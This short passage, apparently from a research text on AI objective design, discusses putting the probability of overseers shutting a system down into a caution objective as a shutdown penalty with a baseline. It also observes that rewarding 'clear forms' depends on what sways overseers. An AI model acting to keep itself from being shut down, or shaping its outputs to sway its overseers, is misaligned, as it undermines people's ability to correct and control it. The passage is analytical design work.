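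Designers could add the probability that the overseers shut the system down to the measures that the caution objective protects, which would put a shutdown penalty and its baseline inside the ranking. They could also apply Hudson's transformation to a goal that already rewards clear forms and prompt warnings. They would then have to define a clear form, and that definition depends on what the overseers notice and what sways them.
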